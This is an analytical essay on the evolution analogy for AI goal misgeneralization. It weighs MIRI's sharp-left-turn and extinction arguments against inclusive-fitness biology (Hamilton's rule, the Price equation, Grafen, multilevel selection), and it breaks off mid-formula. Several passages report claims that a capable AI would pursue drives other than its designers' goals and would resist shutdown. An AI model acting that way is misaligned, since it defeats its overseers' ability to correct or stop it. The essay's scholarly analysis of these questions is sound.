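# Does inclusive fitness weaken or strengthen the evolution argument for goal misgeneralization?

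## The argument from evolution and what it is meant to show

The argument from evolution is an argument by analogy in AI alignment, the field that tries to get AI systems to pursue the goals their designers intend. Natural selection shaped humans by one standard, reproductive success, yet people do not organize their lives around it. They use contraception and eat more sugar than is good for them. Developers shape an AI system in a broadly similar way, by rewarding some results over others, so the system may also end up pursuing something other than what they rewarded. Writers' conclusions range from the modest (training does not guarantee a goal) to the extreme (human extinction).

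The argument depends heavily on what "reproductive success" means. Popular versions equate it with having many children. Evolutionary biologists use a broader measure, inclusive fitness, which also counts the help an individual gives to the reproduction of relatives. A childless woman who helps her sister raise a large family has failed completely by the popular standard, but she may have done rather well by the biologists' standard. Whether the analogy survives this correction is first a question about biology, and only then one about AI.

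### Goal misgeneralization

Goal misgeneralization occurs when a trained system keeps its abilities in new conditions but pursues a goal other than the one its training rewarded. Suppose a company trains an assistant to put urgent e-mails at the top of an inbox, and during training every urgent e-mail happens to come from the head of department. The assistant then moves to another office, where clients send the urgent messages and the head of department sends jokes. It still reads and sorts as well as before, but it puts the jokes at the top. Training correctly rewarded it for prioritizing urgent messages, but prioritizing messages from the head of department fitted the training data equally well, and the assistant learned to do that instead.

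If the new office had written in Finnish and the assistant had shuffled the inbox at random, the assistant would simply have lost ability. If the company had rewarded whatever users opened fastest, and so taught the assistant to promote gossip, the reward itself would have been wrong, which is known as specification gaming. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) reserves the term "goal misgeneralization" for cases where the feedback is correct but more than one goal is consistent with it.

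Goal misgeneralization has two formal definitions. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) considers a system's path τ through a new environment. It compares the probability p_agt(τ) that an agent pursuing some reward produced the path with the probability p_dev(τ) that an unoptimized "device" with fixed behaviour did. Goal misgeneralization occurs when the system earns little of the intended reward and p_agt(τ) is larger on average than p_dev(τ). Shah and colleagues' definition does not use probabilities. It requires that the system be capable of the intended task in the new setting, possibly after some quick tuning, but that its actual behaviour fail at that task and succeed at another. They add that the system does not need an inner representation of a goal or a "desire" for it. This matters a lot for the human case, because much of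 the evolution argument is about what people want.

### The premises and their history

Here, "selection criterion" means whatever a selection or training process rewards, whether or not the resulting system has it as a goal. The argument runs as follows.

1. Natural selection favoured human ancestors by a single criterion, fitness, for a very long time.
2. Humans do not pursue fitness for its own sake, and with modern technology they often act against it.
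3. AI training resembles natural selection where it counts: each process keeps whatever produces good results, and neither writes a goal directly into the system.
4. So a trained AI system may pursue something other than what its training rewarded.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), told most of this story in an early essay, *Thou Art Godshatter*. Animals evolved rewards for eating and mating long before any of them could reason about reproduction. When animals that could plan evolved, they planned how to get more of the rewards they already had.

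Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) then introduced technical terms for the analogy in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. In their terms, evolution is a "base optimizer", a process that searches for designs that score well. The human brain is a "mesa-optimizer", a product of that search that itself searches for ways to reach goals, which may differ from what the base optimizer selects for. In a footnote, they call the comparison "an evocative analogy" and, to some extent, an existence proof, but add that they do not expect it to stand up to intense scrutiny.

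Yudkowsky put far more weight on the evolution argument in 2022, in MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, a numbered list of reasons to expect advanced AI to kill everyone. In point 16, he argues that training hard on an exact loss function (the score that training drives down) does not create a system that keeps pursuing that function in new conditions. His evidence is that natural selection applied a simple criterion to humans with great consistency, yet people do not explicitly pursue it. In point 15, he says humans broke with fitness late and all at once, during a burst of technology that included contraception, rather than when farming began. Natural selection could not keep up with the change. A rapid gain in AI ability might likewise undo many safeguards together. He also offers a reason for the asymmetry between skill and goals. A false belief gets corrected because predictions based on it fail, but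 nothing corrects a goal that happens to agree with the loss function on every case that training covers.

Nate Soares, also of MIRI, builds a forecast on the same asymmetry in *A central AI alignment problem*. He predicts a "sharp left turn", in which an AI system's abilities at some point begin to work far outside its training but its good behaviour does not. Our ape ancestors ate because they were hungry and could not reason about fitness. Humans can, but they still eat for pleasure, and they invented condoms. Soares compares general ability to a basin that many kinds of training push a system into, because accurate thinking is useful almost everywhere. He sees no comparably strong pull towards the designers' goals. He also argues that a capable system has reasons to resist shutdown whatever it wants, so growing ability weakens the restraints that training put in. Soares grants that human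 developers start from a better position than natural selection did, because they can foresee the trouble and adjust.

Yudkowsky and Soares brought the argument to a general readership with *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), whose fourth chapter rests on it. The leading example in the book's online supplement, *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, is a squirrel. Squirrels with a slight urge to bury nuts survived more winters, so the urge spread, although squirrels understood neither winter nor genes. A squirrel could conceivably plan its nut stores in order to propagate its genes, but it would need a much better brain, and its ancestors had to survive the winter before they had one. Yudkowsky and Soares expect AI training to produce crude drives for the same reason, which is that crude drives are the easiest thing to find that works.

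The argument is now standard enough to appear in introductory lecture notes. In *Deep Learning for Physicists*, Hanada (2026) calls humans "a famous example" of a learned goal that differs from the training goal, and gives the training goal as leaving more offspring.

The criterion changes from one telling to the next:

| Telling | Selection criterion | Signs that humans depart from it |
|---|---|---|
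| *Thou Art Godshatter* | Inclusive genetic fitness | Birth control, sweets |
| Hubinger and colleagues | Inclusive genetic fitness; frequency of one's gene variants | Decisions not to have children |
| Langosco and colleagues | Genetic fitness; number of descendants | Greater concern with food and love |
| MIRI, *AGI Ruin* | Inclusive reproductive fitness, in one place "relative" | Contraception |
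| Soares | Inclusive genetic fitness | Condoms, attachment to good food |
| Supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* | Passing on one's genes | Junk food |
| Hanada | Leaving more offspring | Contraception, sweet food |

Several of these writers name inclusive fitness, or something close to it. The imprecision is mostly in their evidence. Contraception affects how many children a person has, but in these passages none of the writers counts what people do for their relatives' children before judging that humans fall short.

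### A weak conclusion and a strong one

The human case easily supports the weak conclusion that a system trained on some criterion X need not want X, even if it understands both X and the process that made it. Every animal is an example of a system that need not want what it was trained on, though most are trivial examples because they have no idea what fitness is. Humans are the only biological example of a system that also has this understanding. Many people have read Darwin, and very few of them set out to maximize their fitness as a result.

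The strong conclusion is that we should *expect* a capable trained system to depart disastrously from what its training rewarded. Yudkowsky and Soares hold the most extreme form of this view. *IABIED Book Review* quotes their thesis that if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like current techniques, then "everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die".

One instance proves that something can happen, but it is poor evidence of how often it happens or how badly it turns out. Yudkowsky answers in MIRI's list that human evolution is the one observed case of an outer process producing general intelligence, so it should outweigh any number of cases where the process did not produce it. That answer depends on premise 3, which critics have disputed directly. The post *selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent* argues that training a model for a particular task is less like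 natural selection than like a breeder's work. A breeder chooses traits on purpose and can change course if the animals turn out aggressive.

*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) accepts the biology but draws the opposite conclusion. It argues that humans have no single goal, because fitness works in them through many "vicarious selectors", or inner stand-ins for fitness. The paper concludes that any truly intelligent agent must be similarly flexible, and that obsession with one goal would confine an AI system to a narrow niche. This argument has some force against stories about a machine that cares only about paperclips, but less against Soares and Yudkowsky, who also expect a mess of drives and fear that human welfare will not be among them.

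### Motive and outcome

The claim that humans are misaligned with evolution can be about motive or outcome. A creature is misaligned in motive if it does not value the selection criterion for its own sake, and misaligned in outcome if it scores much lower on the criterion than its opportunities allow. A creature can easily be misaligned in one way but not the other. An oak wants nothing, so it is misaligned in motive, but it may still spread its acorns about as well as its site permits. A man may want many descendants for their own sake but gamble away the money he needed to raise them, in which case he is misaligned only in outcome.

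The standard texts shift between these senses. Point 16 of MIRI's list is about motive, since it concerns what humans explicitly pursue. Point 15 must be about outcome, because people had never wanted fitness, even before contraception. As Yudkowsky remarks in *Thou Art Godshatter*, nobody had an explicit concept of inclusive fitness before the twentieth century. Contraception could break only the link between what people did want and how many children they had as a result.

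A difference in motive is enough to support the weak conclusion. The strong conclusion also requires a difference in outcome, because a difference in motive that never affects results does no harm. The technical definitions depend on results too. Langosco and colleagues require a low score in the new environment, and Shah and colleagues require failure at the intended task. By either definition, humans are a case of goal misgeneralization only if they score badly on what selection favoured, and we cannot judge that without specifying what selection favoured.

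The debate *Are humans misaligned with evolution?* includes one statement of the outcome sense, that humans "very very obviously" fail to maximize the relative frequency of their genes, given the opportunities they have. The reply there is that individual failure is normal, because in many species only a small fraction ever reproduce, and selection works by trying many variants at once and losing most of them. In the comments, Jacob Cannell goes further and counts humanity as an alignment success because, measured by the species' whole set of genes, it has done enormously well. Both sides accept the birth figures but differ on whether to judge individuals against their opportunities or the species as a whole.

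### What a corrected criterion could change

Explaining what a correction would involve requires three terms from biology. A gene variant, or allele, is one of the alternative forms of a gene in a population. Fitness is the expected contribution of an individual, or of a gene variant, to later generations. Relatedness, written r, is how much more likely than average two individuals are to share a gene variant. It is about 1/2 for full siblings and 1/4 for an aunt and niece. Relatedness is measured against the average because humans share most of their genes even with chimpanzees, and selection can only act on what varies within a breeding population.

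Suppose the childless woman's help lets her sister raise two children who would otherwise not have existed. If we count only her own children, she scores 0. Inclusive fitness weights her sister's two extra children by the relatedness between the sisters, 1/2, so they count as one child of her own. Counting shared gene variants gives the same answer, because she is related to each niece or nephew by 1/4 and would be related to her own child by 1/2. Whether she is misaligned in outcome then depends on how many children of her own the same effort would have raised. She is two short if it would have raised three, but has lost nothing if it would have raised one.

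Correcting the criterion would weaken the argument if many people with few children made up most of the difference through their relatives, as in the last case. The apparent failure would then be partly a measurement error. The correction would also weaken the argument if the corrected quantity were close to something people want for its own sake, such as the welfare of their kin. The post *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target* raises the more radical possibility that selection favours particular traits, which change over time, and that fitness only measures how strongly it favours them. If so, premise 1 is wrong, and evolution is a poor model of training towards one fixed target.

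Counting kin could equally make humans look worse at maximizing fitness. If people with few children do little extra for their relatives, or pass up easy chances to help them, then those are further missed opportunities to spread their genes. And if success is measured by a gene variant's share of the population rather than its number of copies, the size of the human population no longer counts as evidence of success, because a variant can become more numerous while its share falls.

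Using inclusive fitness as the criterion might also change the argument very little. In *Humans aren't fitness maximizers*, Soares uses thought experiments to argue that people don't want inclusive fitness any more than they want as many children as possible. If he is right, the weak conclusion holds under either description of the criterion. The strong conclusion would still depend on the size of the gap in outcome and on premise 3, which facts about kinship don't help establish.

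## Population genetics and what natural selection favours

A bird that gives an alarm call makes itself easier for a predator to find. If natural selection favoured only traits that raise their bearer's own reproduction, callers should have left fewer young than silent birds, and calling should have died out. The mathematical models of the early 1960s could explain sacrifices for an animal's own offspring but not for other animals. Hamilton (1964), in *The Genetical Evolution of Social Behaviour. I*, pointed out that offspring are special mainly because they are close relatives. Parental care spreads because a child has an even chance of carrying the parent's gene for it, and a full brother or sister of the parent has the same chance of carrying that gene.

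### Hamilton's rule

Suppose a gene variant makes its carriers help their sisters, and a fraction p of all copies of the gene in the population are this variant. Helping reduces the carrier's number of offspring by c and increases her sister's by b. Four steps show when the variant spreads.

1. On average, a fraction r = 1/2 of the sister's genes are copies of the helper's own, inherited from the same parent.
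2. The remaining 1 − r are in effect a random sample of the population, so they contain the variant at its average share, p.
3. The variant's expected share among the sister's genes is therefore r + (1 − r)p, which is r(1 − p) above average. A helper who carries two copies of the variant is 1 − p above average.
4. The sister's extra births push the variant's share up in proportion to b × r(1 − p). The helper's lost births push it down in proportion to c × (1 − p). The factor (1 − p) cancels, and the variant spreads when rb > c.

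Hamilton's derivation covers any number of variants and every kind of relative, but it uses the same split. A fraction r of an act's effect on a relative falls on copies of the actor's genes. The rest, which Hamilton calls the "diluting effect", falls on genes in the proportions already present in the population. This part affects how fast a variant's share changes, but never whether it rises or falls.

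In Hamilton's model, selection favours helping a relative only if the recipient's gain is more than 1/r times the helper's loss, where r is their relatedness. The gain must be more than twice the loss for a full sibling, four times for a half-sibling and eight times for a first cousin, so an animal would die to save three brothers but not one. A variant that benefits its carrier's siblings also spreads at half the speed of one that gives the same benefit to the carrier.

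The model covers only organisms that breed once, at the end of a fixed period, and most of its results assume random mating. Selection must also be slow, because strong selection changes how often relatives share a variant. The rule fails for a mutation that has just appeared, since the carrier's siblings may not have it.

In *The Genetical Evolution of Social Behaviour. II*, Hamilton (1964) proposed a general principle, which he admitted was not rigorous. In each kind of social situation, an individual "will seem to value" its neighbours' fitness against its own according to relatedness. One of his examples comes from moths studied by the biologist Blest. A camouflaged moth that has finished breeding can only harm its relatives by staying alive, because a predator that finds it learns to spot others like it. A moth with warning colours helps its relatives by staying alive, because predators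 learn from it to keep away. Blest found that, as expected, the camouflaged moths died sooner after breeding than the moths with warning colours. The word "seem" matters because these moths behave much as they would if they were trying to increase their inclusive fitness, but nobody supposes that they care about their relatives.

### Counting each child once

Hamilton defined an individual's inclusive fitness by subtraction and then addition. Start with the number of offspring the individual raises. Take away whatever part is due to help or harm from others. Then add the individual's effects on other people's offspring, each multiplied by relatedness. In symbols:

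inclusive fitness = 1 + d + Σ rⱼeⱼ

The 1 is the model's baseline unit of reproduction, d is the effect of the individual's own traits on its number of offspring, and eⱼ is their effect on relative j's number of offspring.

If a woman forgoes one child to help her full sister, d falls by 1. Her help must produce two extra nieces or nephews to offset that loss, and three for a net gain in inclusive fitness.

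A common error in calculating a woman's inclusive fitness is to credit her with nieces and nephews who would have been born anyway. Suppose her sister has five children but would have had three without her help. The woman's credit is 2 × 1/2 = 1, the equivalent of one child of her own. Multiplying all five by 1/2 would wrongly give 2.5. By the same method, a woman who never helped her sister would get 1.5 for the three children the sister had without her. The sister's own inclusive fitness includes only three of her five children, because the other two were born as a result of the woman's help.

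Wild and West (2026), in *Inclusive fitness and folk inclusive fitness*, state the principle as a rule that each offspring should be counted only once. They apply it to birds and mammals that delay breeding to help at a relative's nest or den. Such a helper may later receive help herself, but that benefit should be credited to whoever gives the later help. Counting it again as a benefit of her own helping makes helping look more beneficial than it is, and models that directly track the genes confirm this.

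Wild and West argue against a rival measure from Fromhage and colleagues, "folk inclusive fitness", which adds the help an individual receives back into the total. Fromhage and Jennions motivated it with a species that breeds only in pairs, where one partner reproduces and the other helps. If inclusive fitness strips out everything that depends on a partner, it gives the absurd result that a helper scores 2r for its partner's two young, while a breeder scores 0 for two young of its own. Wild and West reply that Hamilton's definition removes only the effects of differences between an individual's social surroundings and the population average, so average help stays in the baseline. For modern humans, the baseline would include the effect of a vaccination programme that reaches every child, while an aunt who pays for her niece's operation would get credit for the difference she makes.

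An animal also affects its relatives by competing with them. Wild and West model offspring that either stay in the group where they were born or leave, at a risk μ of dying on the way. Leaving frees a place that a relative may fill. In a population where everybody stays, natural selection favours leaving when relatedness among group members exceeds μ. An animal can therefore raise its inclusive fitness by giving up its place, without feeding or guarding any relatives.

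This makes inclusive fitness much harder to measure than family size. A register can show that a childless man has six nephews, but not how many of them exist because of him. Allen (2025) says in *Embracing the complexity of cooperation* that the costs and benefits in Hamilton's rule cannot be measured directly at all, because so many unknowable events affect how many offspring an organism leaves. Researchers can still estimate averages across many people. But to show that people make up for having no children by helping their relatives have more, they need evidence of how many children those relatives would have had without the help.

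### The Price equation and Fisher's theorem

Hamilton's rule gives the direction of change for one kind of trait. In 1970 George Price published an equation for change in general:

w̄Δp̄ = Cov(w, p) + E(wΔp)

Here p is the fraction of an individual's copies of a gene that are a given variant, w is the individual's number of offspring, and a bar marks an average over the population. The covariance is positive if carriers tend to have more offspring than non-carriers. The last term covers differences, such as those caused by mutation, between what parents carry and what they pass on. It is zero when inheritance is fair.

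Suppose two carriers of a variant have three offspring each by cloning, while two non-carriers have one each. The variant's share starts at 1/2, average fitness is 2, and the covariance between fitness and carrying the variant is 1/2. Dividing the covariance by average fitness gives a predicted rise of 1/4, to 3/4. Counting the offspring gives the same share, since six of the eight are carriers.

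*The causal meaning of Hamilton's rule* derives Hamilton's rule from the Price equation in a few steps. It treats an individual's fitness as a straight-line function of its own gene share p and its social partners' average share p′, so that w = α − cp + bp′ plus an error term. Substituting this into the Price equation shows that the variant's share changes in proportion to (rb − c) times the variance of p. Here r is relatedness, a regression coefficient that measures how well an individual's own genes predict its partners' genes. Since a variance cannot be negative, the variant spreads whenever rb > c.

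The Price equation holds for every population because it is an algebraic identity. It shows that the change in a variant's frequency due to selection equals the covariance between carrying the variant and number of offspring, measured relative to the population average. It does not prove that average fitness rises or that organisms become well designed.

Ronald Fisher's "fundamental theorem of natural selection", published in 1930, seems to guarantee that mean fitness never falls. In its usual wording, the rate of increase in mean fitness equals the additive genetic variance in fitness, the part of the variation in fitness due to the average effects of single gene copies. A variance is never negative, so the rate of increase shouldn't be either.

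However, mean fitness sometimes falls, and selection can be the cause. *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target* retells a textbook example about fruiting bushes. Some bushes evolve a trunk, shade their neighbours and take their water and nutrients. Trunks spread until the whole population consists of trees, which shade one another. Each tree puts so much energy into its trunk that it bears less fruit than the old bushes did. At every step, selection favoured the plants that did better than their rivals, but the population ended up with fewer offspring per plant.

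The philosopher Birch explains in *Natural selection and the maximization of fitness* how Fisher's theorem can still be exactly true. In a reading that Price proposed in 1972, the theorem covers only the part of the change in mean fitness that would have occurred if each variant's average effect had stayed at its starting value. That part equals σ²/W̄, the additive genetic variance divided by mean fitness, and is never negative.

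Selection itself alters the average effects, so Birch rejects the idea that selection causes only the partial change and the environment causes the rest. In the tree example, trunks became less useful because selection had made them common. The philosopher Samir Okasha suggested that the theorem describes selection in a constant environment, provided that "environment" includes the other genes around. Birch answers that where genes interact, selection cannot act without changing the environment in this broad sense, so the guarantee applies to a situation that never occurs.

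### Does selection maximize inclusive fitness?

Hamilton proved that average inclusive fitness always rises in his model if individuals only confer benefits on one another. If they can also do harm, each generation's change still starts toward a higher average but may overshoot and leave the average lower than before.

Biologists who study behaviour, by contrast, usually take maximization to mean that each animal acts as if it were choosing the option that gives it the highest inclusive fitness, and they check whether real behaviour matches. This method could be sound even if mean fitness falls, because each bush that grows a trunk is still doing the best it can against its neighbours.

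The biologist Alan Grafen set out to justify the method with proofs, in a project called Formal Darwinism. As Birch explains, Grafen uses the Price equation to describe how genes' shares change, and borrows from economics the idea of an optimization programme, a set of available options and a quantity to maximize. He then proves links between the two. If every individual takes the best available option, two conditions hold: no possible gene would be expected to change its share (there is no scope for selection), and no available alternative would spread if it appeared. Conversely, if both conditions hold, every individual must be taking the best available option. When individuals differ in how well they do, each gene's share changes in line with how the gene covaries with success.

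Grafen first proved this for behaviour that affects nobody else. When he extended the proofs to social behaviour in 2006, they worked only when the quantity being maximized was inclusive fitness. So if natural selection generally makes organisms look as though they are maximizing something, the leading candidate is inclusive fitness, not number of children. Grafen concluded that biologists can generally expect "something close to fitness maximization".

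Birch thinks this overstates what the proofs establish. They assume no mutation, fair inheritance and the same options for everyone, and the 2006 version also assumes that an option's success does not depend on how common it is. His deeper objection is that Grafen's two conditions are not equivalent to the population being stable. For example, one copy of the sickle-cell variant protects against malaria, but two copies cause serious disease. Selection therefore keeps both the sickle-cell and the normal variant in the population, which settles into a stable state even though many people's genetic makeup is far from the best available.

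The opposite case is a population in which everyone carries one copy of each variant. Everyone is then as fit as possible, and Grafen's conditions for an optimum hold. In the next generation, about a quarter will have two copies of one variant and a quarter two copies of the other, so the optimum lasts only one generation. Okasha and Paternotte raise a related worry, which Birch takes up. Grafen's "possible genes" can be purely hypothetical, so his framework implies scope for selection wherever individuals differ in fitness, even if no actual gene will change in frequency.

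Mutation may eventually overcome such obstacles. Peter Hammerstein compared evolution to a streetcar that genetic details hold up at temporary stops before it reaches a last stop, where organisms do what is best for them. Birch notes that evolution reaches that last stop only if the environment stays the same long enough. That is a demanding condition for a species that has gone from foraging to cities in about ten thousand years. Birch recommends giving up the search for a universal principle and showing, trait by trait, that the conditions for maximization were met.

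### The dispute over Hamilton's rule

In 2010 Martin Nowak, Corina Tarnita and Edward O. Wilson argued that inclusive fitness theory rests on restrictive assumptions and is unnecessary because ordinary models of natural selection suffice. Defenders of the theory published replies in 2011, and the debate has continued since. *The general version of Hamilton's rule* (van Veelen, 2025) quotes the two extreme positions, that the rule "almost never holds" and that inclusive fitness is "as general as the genetical theory of natural selection itself".

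Much of the disagreement between these claims is about definitions. In *Can Hamilton's rule be violated?*, van Veelen (2018) found that the rule cannot fail if b and c are defined by a regression on the observed data, but that it can fail if they are counterfactual, measuring what would have happened had the individual behaved differently. The worked example of the two sisters uses the counterfactual definition.

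*The inclusive fitness controversy* (Birch, 2017) compares the regression version of Hamilton's rule to the statement that a candidate wins the US presidency if and only if they get more than 269 electoral votes. The statement is correct, but it neither predicts nor explains the result. Anyone who has the data to calculate r, b and c exactly already knows whether the trait spread. Birch still finds the rule useful for sorting explanations. If a trait spreads even though it lowers its bearer's lifetime reproduction, either relatives benefit or something other than selection between organisms caused the spread.

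His assessment of inclusive fitness as a property of an individual is more relevant to the evolution argument. Crediting each offspring to the individual who caused it requires splitting everyone's reproduction into separate contributions, each depending only on the individual who made it. Real behaviour often doesn't meet this condition. For example, a bird that has just given an alarm call has already revealed its position to the predator, so it gains less from a neighbour's call than a silent bird would. The value of the neighbour's help depends on what the recipient did, so their contributions can't be cleanly separated.

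Defenders answer that the problem nearly disappears for small changes. If ordinary birds call with probability q and mutants call with probability q + δ, where δ is tiny, a mutant's direct effects on itself and its neighbours are proportional to δ. The troublesome interaction between two mutants is proportional to δ², which is small enough to ignore. Critics object that this supports two doubtful assumptions with a third. Birch replies that Hamilton had an independent reason to care about small changes. Like Fisher, he thought that complex organs and behaviours evolve through many slight improvements, because a large random change is much more likely to overshoot. If so, inclusive fitness is a good approximation for how such traits evolve.

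van Veelen takes a different way out and lets the rule grow with the facts. In place of a single benefit, his general version has a sum:

Σ rₖₗbₖₗ > c

Each b measures one way the genes of the two partners affect fitness, and each r measures the matching genetic association. When effects add up, the sum reduces to Hamilton's rb > c. If two helpers produce an extra benefit together, the sum gains a second term with coefficient (1 − r)p̄ + r, where p̄ is the variant's share of the population.

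A made-up case shows how this changes the number of nieces that offset one child. Suppose two sisters are related by 1/2, helping has a cost of 1 and an ordinary benefit of 0.8, and there is an extra benefit of 1 when both sisters are helpers. While the variant is very rare, the left-hand side is 0.4 + 0.5 = 0.9, and selection works against helping. When the variant reaches 40% of the population, the left-hand side is 0.4 + 0.7 = 1.1, and selection favours the same behaviour. The break-even point is 20%. Two nieces therefore offset one child only when the effects of helping are additive. Allen welcomes the new rule for describing cooperation more realistically, but points out that, like the regression version, it does not predict the outcome of selection.

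These critiques concern fitness maximization in biology, and their theorems have no direct bearing on how AI training works. They do affect premise 1 of the evolution argument, that natural selection favoured human ancestors by a single criterion. Inclusive fitness is a good approximation to such a criterion for gradual change, but selection need not maximize it. A population can fall short of the maximum because of the way genes combine, even in the environment that shaped it. So a shortfall in fitness today does not by itself show that human goals have diverged from what selection favoured. One also has to show that people did better in earlier environments, or that they now pass up available chances to increase their fitness.

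### Do the targets of selection keep changing?

Kaj Sotala's *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target* attacks premise 1 more directly, and it is about AI. It argues that fitness only measures how strong selection is, and its main example is the peppered moth. Light moths were once the norm in England because birds found them hard to see. When factories blackened some cities, dark moths were better camouflaged and became more common. When the pollution cleared, light moths took over again. Suppose each moth has 300 offspring. If 1% of the light ones survive, a light moth's fitness is 3. If 1.33% of the dark ones survive, a dark moth's fitness is 4. These fitness values measure the strength of the advantage, but selection favours a particular colour, which changed as the pollution came and went.

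Sotala then imagines a breeder who likes light moths. The breeder has 100 moths, and the light variant's share is 60%. All the light moths breed, as do three-quarters of the intermediate ones and half of the dark ones, which raises the light variant's share to 67.5% in the next generation. The breeder was optimizing for lightness. One can calculate that each light variant left 45 copies and each dark variant 32.5, but it would be odd to say that the breeder was optimizing for fitness. The equations are the same if birds do the selecting, so Sotala concludes that fitness isn't the target there either.

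In some bacteria, the trait that selection favours can reverse without any outside change. Some strains make both a toxin and its antidote. While these strains are rare, the toxin kills their competitors and they spread. Once every survivor has the antidote, making the toxin wastes energy, so strains that have stopped making it do better. When the toxin is gone, the antidote also wastes energy and disappears. This leaves the population vulnerable to the toxin, so selection favours making it again.

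In the comments, a critic accepts nearly all of the biology but says that the traits are "not drawn from a hat". The breeder could pick a colour at random and then arrange for moths of that colour to be fit. In the wild, chance determines whether the air is sooty or clean, but the favoured colour depends on what helps moths survive and reproduce. The critic compares this with AlphaGo, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against versions of itself. A trick may win games early in training, when opponents are weak, and lose them later, when opponents have learned to counter it. The rewarded tactics change, but the program is always rewarded for winning. Sotala replies that the bacteria are more like a program rewarded for winning, then for losing, then for winning again.

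The critic's argument is stronger here. Making a toxin is a tactic for leaving descendants, and at every stage of the cycle, the strain that spreads is the one whose members leave more descendants than their rivals. Sotala also points out that whatever gets selected has the highest fitness by definition. This is true if fitness means the number of offspring counted afterwards. But if fitness means the *expected* contribution to later generations, it can be estimated in advance. Someone who knew about the soot and the birds' eyesight, for example, could have predicted which colour of moth would do better.

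Birch was writing about biology, but his argument gives the general form of the reply. He imagines a social strategy that evolves in stages. Selection first improves what the animal does for itself, then increases what it does for relatives, and finally reduces how much of its own reproduction it gives up to help them. The animal's own reproduction doesn't predict which traits selection favours at every stage, because it falls in the middle one. Inclusive fitness does, because at each stage a small change spreads if and only if it raises inclusive fitness. This makes inclusive fitness a selection criterion, even though the traits under selection change.

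Sotala is right that selection acts on differences between variants that exist at the same time in the same conditions, not on how close an organism comes to an ideal. This is how trees could replace more fruitful bushes. It is also reasonable to expect creatures to end up wanting things that were repeatedly useful, such as living children, rather than fitness in the abstract. But that expectation fits the weak conclusion, which Sotala accepts outright in the comments. The disagreement is about how far we should expect behaviour to drift from what selection favoured, and the examples of the moths and the bacteria cannot settle it. Sotala's evidence on that point is about family size, which can be checked against demographic records.

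### Traits and molecules

*The Evolution Argument Sucks*, a 2026 post, objects to tellings in which a gene's "goal" is to produce as many copies as possible of a particular molecule. Selection acts on Mendelian genes, which are units of heredity that make offspring resemble their parents, and not on molecular genes, which are stretches of DNA.

The post's evidence is that organisms do not stockpile DNA. An animal could duplicate its genome several more times in every cell using very few extra resources. If fitness were measured by the number of DNA molecules, selection should have produced this duplication everywhere. Instead, some cells get rid of DNA they do not need, as human red blood cells do when they lose their nuclei. Extra DNA adds to fitness only if it leads to new individuals who inherit the trait. The post allows for borderline cases, such as viruses and stretches of DNA that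 copy themselves within a genome.

So humans aren't misaligned by evolution's standard just because they don't want to fill warehouses with their own DNA. *The Evolution Argument Sucks* also gives a fair answer to the point that people may care about passing on their traits but not their genes. For the purposes of selection, having offspring who inherit one's traits is passing on one's genes, whether or not the parent knows what genes are.

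The post then argues that most people want a future with many people like themselves in body and mind, and therefore want their genes to spread. Hamilton's arithmetic does not support this step, because relatedness does not count the gene variants that nearly everyone shares. Helping an unrelated neighbour's children may increase the number of humans, but because r = 0, it does not change the expected frequencies of gene variants. Someone who wants humanity to continue would be as content with a stranger's grandchildren as with their own, although the stranger's grandchildren add nothing to their inclusive fitness.

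## Theories that count groups, species or survival

Inclusive fitness counts what people do for relatives, but people also do a great deal for groups in which hardly anyone is a close relative. They pay taxes, fight in armies and teach other people's children. A childless teacher with few nieces and nephews may still be very useful to the town, or even to the species. Some biologists and AI researchers have therefore looked for the criterion of selection at a larger scale than the family.

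### Selection between groups

Until the 1960s, many biologists assumed that natural selection produces traits for the good of the group. *Kin and multilevel selection in social evolution* (Kramer and Meunier, 2016) describes how that view lost support and later returned in a more careful form. The problem with the original view is that selfish members of a generous group leave more offspring than generous members, so generosity tends to die out within the group. Multilevel selection theory accepts this and treats selection as acting on individuals and groups at the same time, often in opposite directions.

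Kramer and Meunier illustrate this with animals that live in pairs. Each animal has three offspring by default. An altruist gives up one of its own and adds four to its partner's.

| Pair | Each altruist's offspring | Each non-altruist's offspring | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two altruists | 6 | – | 6 |
| Mixed | 2 | 7 | 4.5 |
| Two non-altruists | – | 3 | 3 |

An altruist in a mixed pair has fewer offspring than its partner, but pairs with more altruists have more offspring in total. How the pairs form determines which effect is stronger. Suppose half the animals are altruists and all the animals pair at random. Four typical pairs are then one of altruists, two mixed and one of non-altruists. Altruists produce 16 of the 36 offspring, so their share falls from 50% to 44%. Now suppose animals tend to pair with their own type, so that eight typical pairs are three of altruists, two mixed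 and three of non-altruists. Altruists produce 40 of the 72 offspring, so their share rises from 50% to 56%.

Whether altruism spreads depends on F, the fraction of the variance in altruism that lies between pairs rather than within them. Selection between pairs raises the altruists' share in proportion to 3F, because a pair of altruists averages three more offspring per animal than a pair of non-altruists. Selection within pairs lowers it in proportion to 5(1 − F), because an altruist in a mixed pair has five fewer offspring than its partner. Altruism spreads when 3F > 5(1 − F), or F > 5/8. F is 1/2 under random pairing, so altruism declines, and 3/4 in the sorted population, so it spreads.

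Real groups rarely differ by that much unless their members are close kin. *Multilevel selection analysis of a microbial social trait* examines bacteria that spread over a surface by cooperative swarming. In simulations that started with equal numbers of cooperators and defectors, the cooperators won only when relatedness within colonies exceeded 0.53, slightly above the 0.5 of full siblings.

### The equivalence with kin selection

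Hamilton's rule gives the same answer for the pairs. The benefit is 4 and the cost is 1, so altruism should spread when r > 1/4, where r is the probability that an altruist has an altruistic partner minus the probability that a non-altruist does. It is 0 under random pairing and 3/4 − 1/4 = 1/2 in the sorted population. For pairs, F = (1 + r)/2, and substituting this into 3F > 5(1 − F) gives 4r > 1.

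Multilevel selection divides the change in the altruists' share into a part between groups and a part within them, while kin selection divides the same change into effects on the actor and effects on others. In 1975 Hamilton used the Price equation to show that the totals agree. *Price's equation made clear* concludes that the decades of dispute were "largely over nothing".

The biologists Arne Traulsen and Martin Nowak disagreed in 2006. In their model, groups grow, sometimes split, and replace other groups when they do. Helping spreads if

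b/c > 1 + N/n + m/q

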